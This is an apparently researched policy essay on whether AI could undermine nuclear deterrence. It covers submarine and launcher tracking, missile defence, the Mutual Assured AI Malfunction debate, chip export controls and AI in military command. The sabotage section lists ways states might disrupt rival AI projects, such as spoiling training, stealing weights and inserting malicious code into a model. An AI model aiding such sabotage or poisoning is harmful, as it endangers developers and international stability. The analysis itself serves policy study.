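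AI would help mainly by searching the images. Winter-Levy thinks that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine, and that photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train a model to recognise them. Finding launchers this way could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bombard, but only if the information is recent. A truck driving at 60 km an hour during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile could end up anywhere within 30 km. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, covering that circle takes roughly 100 warheads. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the radius falls to 10 km and the number of warheads to about 11. Roads and mountains would limit where the truck could go, so fewer warheads would be needed in both cases.

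The defender has cheap ways to respond. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and opaque cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could put this up within weeks or months. The attacker might then build satellites whose lasers detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the defender might seal the covered roads or run its launchers on electricity. By then, the defender would have replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive network in known places.

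Decoys are a simpler defence. If 400 convincing decoys accompany 100 real launchers and the attacker can strike only 200 targets, it will hit about 40 of the real ones on average and leave 60. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, criticises earlier studies for assuming that crews would operate their missiles badly, and finds that simple changes in operation are enough to make mobile missiles survivable today. Li (2007), a Chinese arms control expert, was less confident in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. He doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but thought the American arsenal was so large that their survival was not guaranteed.

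The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a useful practical test of whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. American and Israeli forces, aided by an AI-enabled platform called the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In November the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock, according to ynet's *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (2026). Some of these may be new, since an Israeli source told ynet that Iran was rearming. The attackers didn't use nuclear weapons, which can destroy a launcher even when its precise location is unknown. But they had months, while a disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

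### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most light. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but the ocean is noisy and a modern submarine adds very little to that noise. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has detected the other.

AI can pick out a faint signal only if the sensor has recorded one. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that better processing can't fully make up for quieter submarines, because a detector that responds to fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into a million squares, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that finds 99% of the submarines and gives a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares will report about ten real contacts and 1,000 false ones. The navy would have to investigate all of them while the submarines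 keep moving.

Pimpale also describes the limits of other sensors. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to one eighth. China developed a very sensitive magnetic detector in 2017, but its reported range was 6 km. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a submarine that is shallow or moving fast. Satellite lasers might detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, though not through cloud. Neither satellite method works through sea ice. Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, reaches perhaps 50 to 100 km but reveals the searcher's position. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and covering 30 million would take roughly 1,000 to 4,000 sonars with that range.

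The attacker also has to keep track of the submarines it finds. A one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within about 3.6 km. If the submarine travels at 10 km an hour, an attacker who lost contact an hour ago needs about eight such charges to cover everywhere the submarine could be. After six hours it needs more than 270. Underwater drones could follow submarines more cheaply than crewed boats can. But small drones lack endurance, and a country that noticed them following its missile submarines would regard this as a direct threat.

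Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, improves submarine detection, and only gradually. Stefanick likewise expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Ocean warming may also be making them harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

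According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War, so at least one navy has been wrong to believe its submarines were safe. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), warn that by the 2050s countering detection "may be insuperable". That date is mostly beyond the period Stefanick considers, so both could be right. The more detailed technical studies suggest that submarines will still have the advantage over detection in the mid-2030s.

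### Attacks on command networks

An attacker who can't destroy every weapon could try to block the order to fire. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence and the hardest to assess. It has become more plausible since he spoke, because models that anyone can download can now build complete attacks without human help.

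Those models had access to the software they attacked, but many nuclear networks have no connection to the internet. Testing malware on them would risk discovery, and the target could take the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a highly secret system. Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and Russia reportedly keeps a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand.

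Pimpale accepts most of this and proposes only that an attacker could delay the victim's response. Missiles fired on a low path from submarines near the coast could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes. Faults in early-warning computers might make leaders wait for better information, and he roughly estimates that killing the leaders might add another ten minutes. These delays could protect an attacker from retaliation by missiles in silos. They help much less against submarines, whose crews can wait hours or days before firing.

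### Missile defence

Current American defences could stop very few intercontinental missiles. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises that chance to about 96%, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping all of them.

The usual objection to building more interceptors is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the competition. Pimpale argues that AI could reduce the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival without the same AI still pays $1 million per missile. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for around $20 billion, or $200,000 each.

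Cheaper hardware doesn't remove the physical difficulties of missile defence. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most are out of reach of a given launch site. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together. AI could learn to distinguish them by small differences in heat or movement, but only from realistic data, which a rival can hide or falsify during its own missile tests. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions whether decoys are as effective as experts have long assumed, because American-built systems in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. Those were not intercontinental missiles, so the result may not apply to missiles that are. A country could also avoid missile defences entirely by using other weapons, such as Russia's nuclear-powered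 torpedo, Poseidon.

### Whether a leader would act

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Such certainty would require ruling out decoys and other deceptions, which AI can also help design. The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union did, and chose not to use that advantage to attack.

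Some leaders might strike without being certain of destroying every enemy weapon. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Pimpale adds that greater accuracy would allow much smaller warheads. If half of an attacker's warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo, a yield of 0.3 kilotons would destroy it, and he thinks the whole strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. No intercontinental missile is known to be that accurate. His estimate of deaths also looks low for strikes on targets such as bomber bases, which are often closer to cities than silos are.

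A disarming strike would work best in peacetime, when a leader has least reason to launch one. Chinese and Russian mobile launchers then mostly sit in known garrisons, so a surprise attack would need to find only the submarines at sea. In a crisis, when a leader might fear being attacked first, the launchers disperse and more submarines leave port. Pimpale's plan also relies on missile defence to stop any missiles that survive the strike, but he concedes that nobody could hide a large fleet of interceptors. A rival would probably have years to respond.

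### What the progress of 2026 changes

AI has improved faster than Pimpale assumed. In his longer essay, he says 2026 models can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and he expects models to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, more than three working days. That success rate is lower than the 80% Pimpale used, but models are completing multi-day tasks years earlier than he expected. This strengthens the case for expecting rapid gains in signal processing, guidance and drone control, which are largely software problems.

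It also matters for the exception Winter-Levy and Lalwani made for very fast progress, which deserves more weight now than it did in March. They said dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if one country turned AI into military power faster than its rivals could adapt.

Physical construction hasn't sped up in the same way. Pimpale expects that, even with advanced AI, new satellites would take at least a year or two and new submarines five to seven. He estimates two to four years for a system that tracks submarines and three to five for missile defence. If AI reaches the necessary level only in the mid-2030s, a disarming strike would become possible later that decade.

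He also acknowledges Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Even if AI did 70% of a project's work instantly, the project would still take 30% of its original time, making it only about 3.3 times as fast.

The same reasoning makes Pimpale's tenfold fall in costs look doubtful. At the two rocket companies he examines, research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, 31% to 51% of spending would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the hardware would also have to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. This is conceivable, because some of that cost is office work and some expensive components contain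 cheap parts. Pimpale names mass production as the largest uncertainty, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the habits of factory workers and engineers.

A disarming strike would require both continuous radar coverage of China's roads and reliable tracking of every Chinese submarine. The radar coverage is plausible by the early 2030s, with or without much help from AI, but the submarine tracking is much less likely.

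### What China's progress changes

Pimpale's argument depends on the attacker having a large lead in AI over the victim. If Chinese models stay six to nine months behind American ones, and an American attacker needs two to five years to build its satellites and interceptors, China will have comparable AI long before the system is ready. It could use that AI to design better decoys, quieter submarines and cheaper missiles.

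A short lag is less reassuring when progress is very fast. METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six to nine months behind can complete tasks only a third to a sixth as long as those the leading models can. China also has much less computing power to run its models. But many countermeasures, such as netting and decoys, don't require the best AI.

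Geography also helps China. Stefanick notes that undersea sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters. China's missile submarines operate in protected areas close to its coast, where the main threat to them is American attack submarines. Better Chinese sensors and underwater drones would make those waters more dangerous for the American submarines.

The same technology could in principle threaten America's deterrent. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, but a Chinese attacker would have to find its missile submarines in the open ocean. China is planning a five-layer network of tracking sensors across several seas and oceans, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. Asia Times describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI-based system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival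 to 5%. Two British analysts quoted there caution that this would require many connected sensors and, presumably, detailed data on each target's signature.

Even if that figure is accurate, it is not enough for a disarming strike. If ten American missile submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40%. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. So for now, Chinese progress protects China's deterrent much more than it threatens America's.

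Fear of a disarming strike could still lead China to build more launchers. Suppose Chinese planners want ten launchers to survive an attack. If they think the United States can destroy each one with 90% probability, they need 100. If better tracking raises their estimate to 95%, they need 200, and at 99% they need 1,000. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes a larger nuclear force as one way to offset better tracking.

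The planners can't easily check their estimate. Winter-Levy points out that they can see new satellites but not software that extracts more from existing images. China objected to an American missile defence radar in South Korea partly because it might help tell Chinese warheads from decoys, although its stated purpose was defence against North Korea. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take. A government that fears for its deterrent may drive its launchers faster, rely more on launch on warning or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely.

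China might still fear a disarming strike even if the United States showed restraint. Lieber and Press note that the sensors and precise weapons needed for such a strike are also the basis of modern conventional warfare. The United States will keep improving them whether or not it wants to threaten China's nuclear forces, and Chinese planners will have to guess its intent.

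## Pressure to sabotage or pre-empt a rival's AI project

A government that fears that a rival's AI could weaken its nuclear deterrent might try to stop the rival's project. There are precedents from early in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites both cases and predicts that advanced AI will create the same temptation.

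### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and a state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, they expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, none has much reason to bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, and think it already exists by default.

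*Superintelligence Strategy* identifies an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, as the most worrying activity. In its example, an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a human is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would take one year.

A state that wanted to stop such a project could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

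1. Espionage: reading developers' messages and spying on their devices and offices.
2. Covert sabotage: stealing a model's weights, quietly spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattack: disabling data centres or their power plants, or deleting code.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities: attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

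Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so hackers could do serious damage without the developers realising anyone had interfered.

They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could shield itself might feel free to attack. Similarly, states would agree not to fortify their data centres, and would build them far from cities. They would also make the escalation ladder clear to each other in advance and accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran consumer services.

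### Delaney's version of the argument

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to interfere:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
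2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first premise a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, which puts the whole argument at roughly 25%. That figure would fall to 11% if each estimate were 15 percentage points lower and rise to 48% if each were 15 points higher.

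### Whether China would expect to be disempowered

Delaney points out that superintelligence has no finish line, so China would have little to fear if it reached each level of capability shortly after the United States. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the gap has been only months so far and that China could probably steal an American model.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Stealing a model might not close the gap, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

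Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for the first premise. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives AGI. It could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of contested regions, but it could not safely invade a nuclear power.

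If AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, some analysts expect danger whoever wins the race. Countries afraid of losing their arsenals might let more people order a launch or build systems that retaliate automatically. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

The obstacles to a disarming strike therefore also weaken the case for MAIM. But China might still take large risks to avoid losing influence in Asia, and its leaders would act on their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about their deterrent.

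Chinese experts don't seem to expect a sudden defeat at present. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation reports that they mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. They think policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement in a rival country's AI could quickly make them take it seriously.

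### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states can't measure each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that the rival is racing towards superintelligence. If each side also fears that the other will attack on a mistaken suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

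Even careful governments would eventually make such mistakes. Suppose each side reviews the other's projects four times a year and has a 1% chance each time of wrongly seeing a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one side raises a false alarm within five years is about 33%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would involve poor information and sudden breakthroughs, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce both problems. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. In response to the criticism that MAIM has no clear red line, they propose the recursion itself and argue that vague red lines can also work. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no country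 has tested exactly where that line is.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) didn't create the problem, but the red line of a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, is hard to observe. American laboratories already use their own models to speed up research. The change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them would probably be gradual, and the buildings where it happened would look the same from outside.

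### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that either country could carry out the threat. They argue that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues have fewer targets in mind, because developers train their best models in a few very large data centres. No country can currently defend these centres against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

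The two estimates of difficulty are compatible, since a few attacks might ruin one training run, but it might take hundreds to stop a country from starting again. Delaney also suggests an easier method. China could insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work.

Another RAND objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. The rival would lose its project whether it was sabotaged or stopped voluntarily, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival would at least have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a reasonable case for expecting delay, but it falls well short of establishing the assured malfunction in the theory's name.

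### Whether retaliation would follow

A state that sabotages an AI project has to consider what the victim will do next. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If the threat does deter, it should also discourage China from attacking American data centres.

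Delaney replies that China could escalate slowly, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage to show that it was serious. American voters don't rank dominance over China among their main concerns, and would presumably prefer a negotiated slowdown to nuclear war, especially if China slowed down too. But Washington might think China was bluffing, since China didn't act on many of its past "final warnings".

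Mazarr sees a deeper problem, which is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD discouraged a first strike because the victim could always hit back, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He recommends that both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

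Mazarr's approach is to harden data centres rather than leave them exposed. In this account, a hardened data centre resembles a missile submarine, which makes attacking first pointless. In Hendrycks' account, it resembles a missile defence, which might free its owner to attack. The missile defence comparison seems closer for a project that really could produce dominance, because hardening would protect what the rival fears. But hardening is safer if most such fears are false alarms.

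### When sabotage pays

A simple condition brings these disagreements together. Let p be the chance that the rival's project brings it dominance, s the chance that sabotage stops it, L the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of sabotage, including likely retaliation. Without sabotage, a state's expected loss is p × L. With sabotage it is p × (1 − s) × L, plus C. Sabotage therefore pays when:

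p × s × L > C

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates of real probabilities. L is 100. Covert sabotage has a 15% chance of success and a cost of 2, while missile strikes have a 60% chance of success and a cost of 50.

| Rival's lead | Chance of dominance (p) | Benefit of covert sabotage (cost: 2) | Benefit of missile strikes (cost: 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 90% | 13.5 | 54 |
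| Months | 30% | 4.5 | 18 |
| None | 5% | 0.75 | 3 |

With these numbers, covert sabotage has a net benefit once the chance of dominance passes about 13%, but missile strikes have one only above 83%. Even against a rival that is years ahead, covert sabotage brings a net gain of 11.5 and strikes only 4, so a rational state would turn to missiles only after quieter methods had failed. The main danger is then an escalating series of covert attacks rather than a sudden bombardment. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice.

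The result also depends on nuclear deterrence. If a secure arsenal reduced the loss from being outpaced to 25, covert sabotage would no longer be worthwhile against a lead of months, since its benefit would be only about 1.1. Missile strikes would not be worthwhile in any of the three cases.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related formula for nuclear war. If π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I an upfront loss, the strike is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 102 if the strike has a 50% chance of success and 910 if it has a 10% chance. Under the model's assumptions, nothing similar restrains an AGI race, because the loser could not retaliate. Goldstein and Salib would presumably answer that the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

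### Why a narrowing gap can cut either way

As the country behind catches up, it has less reason to fear being dominated, which is the reassuring effect in the table. But a shorter lead is easier to erase. If China delayed American development by six months while its own work continued at the same pace, it would remove at least two thirds of the current lead of six to nine months, and possibly all of it. The same delay would remove only a sixth of a three-year lead.

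As the leading country, the United States has little reason to sabotage a Chinese project that is years behind, but it has more reason to fear and sabotage one that might overtake its own. AI models that are better at hacking also give both countries more ways to interfere with each other's projects.

Near-equality is safe if progress is gradual, because neither side can turn a small advantage into dominance. If recursive self-improvement could do that, near-equality might be the most dangerous position. In the example above, if each side thought its rival had a 40% chance of achieving dominance, covert sabotage would bring each of them a gain of 6 and a loss of 2.

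Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. DeepSeek V4 is strong in mathematics but weak in hacking, which fits the prediction that fields will advance at different times. The speed of recent progress makes the prediction of small steps less certain, but turning software into working weapons still takes years of construction. For now, being months behind probably gives China reason to spy on American laboratories, and perhaps to interfere with them quietly, but not to bomb them.

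### Chip controls and distillation

A government can also try to slow a rival without attacking anything. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has not tightened the rules steadily. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to curb this. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, face additional licensing requirements.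 Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a Chinese response, but three days later Xi joined Trump's statement on strategic stability in Shenzhen.

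Washington has also acted against distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models. In a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also recommended defences to American developers.

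China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, but the American complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the developers' terms of use and hid their identities.

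### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical networks or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

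China's proposed export controls would change little for most foreign users of Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use it through an API. They would also exempt technology that is already public through open releases. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the proposal as a routine revision not directed at any country. The timing gives some reason to doubt that, but the exemptions suggest that Beijing wants to protect its most sensitive systems without giving up foreign users.

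### Whether preserving a lead keeps the peace

The argument that export controls on chips stabilise relations starts from the importance of computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. They want governments to track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records would help governments see what their rivals were building. A secure lead also gives American companies less reason to neglect safety and Washington less reason to fear being overtaken. A government can also withdraw an export rule much more easily than it can undo a missile strike.

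Chip export controls could provoke conflict if they widen the American lead, because China would then see American dominance as more likely. China's commerce ministry already accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Controls can also make AI projects harder to observe, because companies that can't buy chips openly have a reason to use intermediaries. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China can't buy those chips, it also has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

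So far the evidence supports the milder view. China has answered publicly with protests, threats of countermeasures and export rules of its own. In October the two governments were still making progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). But China was only months behind during this period, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond if controls and a growing shortage of computing power left it years behind.

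Reassurance could reduce that risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how American leaders could convince rivals that the United States would not override their interests even if it gained the power to. Delaney doubts that a promise a country makes before becoming dominant could bind it afterwards. He raises the possibility of building American models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to create a model without that rule, but he thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict constraint.

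## AI in military command and the pledges of human control

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war that no government intended. Armed forces are starting to use it to detect attacks, sort intelligence, write plans and advise commanders. A mistake in any of these tasks could reach the person who decides whether to fire, and the faster the tasks are done, the less time there is to catch it. Since November 2024 the United States and China have made several pledges about AI and human control, but the two governments describe the most recent one differently.

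### From the first warning to the order to fire

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system called Oko showed incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI would add another problem, because a detector learns from examples and there has never been a large nuclear attack to record. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. An enemy might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

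False alarms are as much of a problem in detecting attacks as in searching for submarines, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose leaders in a crisis think there is a 1% chance that an attack is under way. Their system detects 99% of attacks, but raises an alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm then means only a 50% chance of a real attack. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 99%. In peacetime, with a starting chance of one in a million, even both alarms together would mean only about a 1% chance.

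AI could also make early warning safer. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to check the report, and it isn't affected by fatigue.

Intelligence fusion combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. Its errors can be harder to spot than a false alarm, because the commander no longer sees the separate reports that might have contradicted each other. The Soviet Union tried an early version. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which an American presidential advisory board completed in 1990, the KGB fed about 40,000 weighted items into a computer model meant to warn when the United States might be tempted to strike first. A modern system could misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack.

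Planning software is attractive because it is fast. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, an AI tool drew up ten plans in seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. A general involved in the programme said that not all of the tool's plans were workable. Even a workable plan can be dangerous, because some countries run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command posts and radio links. An attack on one of these for ordinary military reasons could look to the enemy like the start of a disarming strike.

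If one side plans and strikes much faster than before, the other may fear losing a war before its leaders have had time to think. Horowitz expects that fear to encourage risky steps such as launch on warning, just as doubts about a country's deterrent do. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war going badly and quickly.

A commander might also ask a language model whether an enemy is bluffing. The model could give a fluent but wrong answer, or one that follows the slant of the question.

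The final step is the order to fire, which governments have partly automated before. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody replied, pass launch authority to local commanders. Uncrewed weapons raise a similar worry because nobody on board can question an order or notice a fault. Russia's Poseidon torpedo, for example, could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. The United States considered flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew but decided against it for nuclear missions.

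### Chinese and American plans

Chinese military writers call the kind of war they are preparing for "intelligentized". The term covers AI in sensors, planning, command and weapons, and the aim is to decide and act faster than the enemy. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon.

Much of the public evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek comes from procurement notices. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that can carry out support missions on its own at 50 km an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would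 take human planners 48 hours.

A tender shows what a unit wants to buy but not whether it works, and the university had reason to advertise its result. The university's figure works out to about five milliseconds per scenario, which suggests that the model was sorting scenarios quickly more than judging them as a planner would, unless many copies ran at once. None of these examples concerns nuclear weapons, but they show why an open-weight model suits an army, which can run it on a closed network and train it further on military data.

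*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese defence journals by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, found Chinese specialists worried about poor data, unreliable systems and the risk that AI would cause unwanted escalation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* surveys articles from around the May 2026 summit. In these articles, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports red lines, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone.

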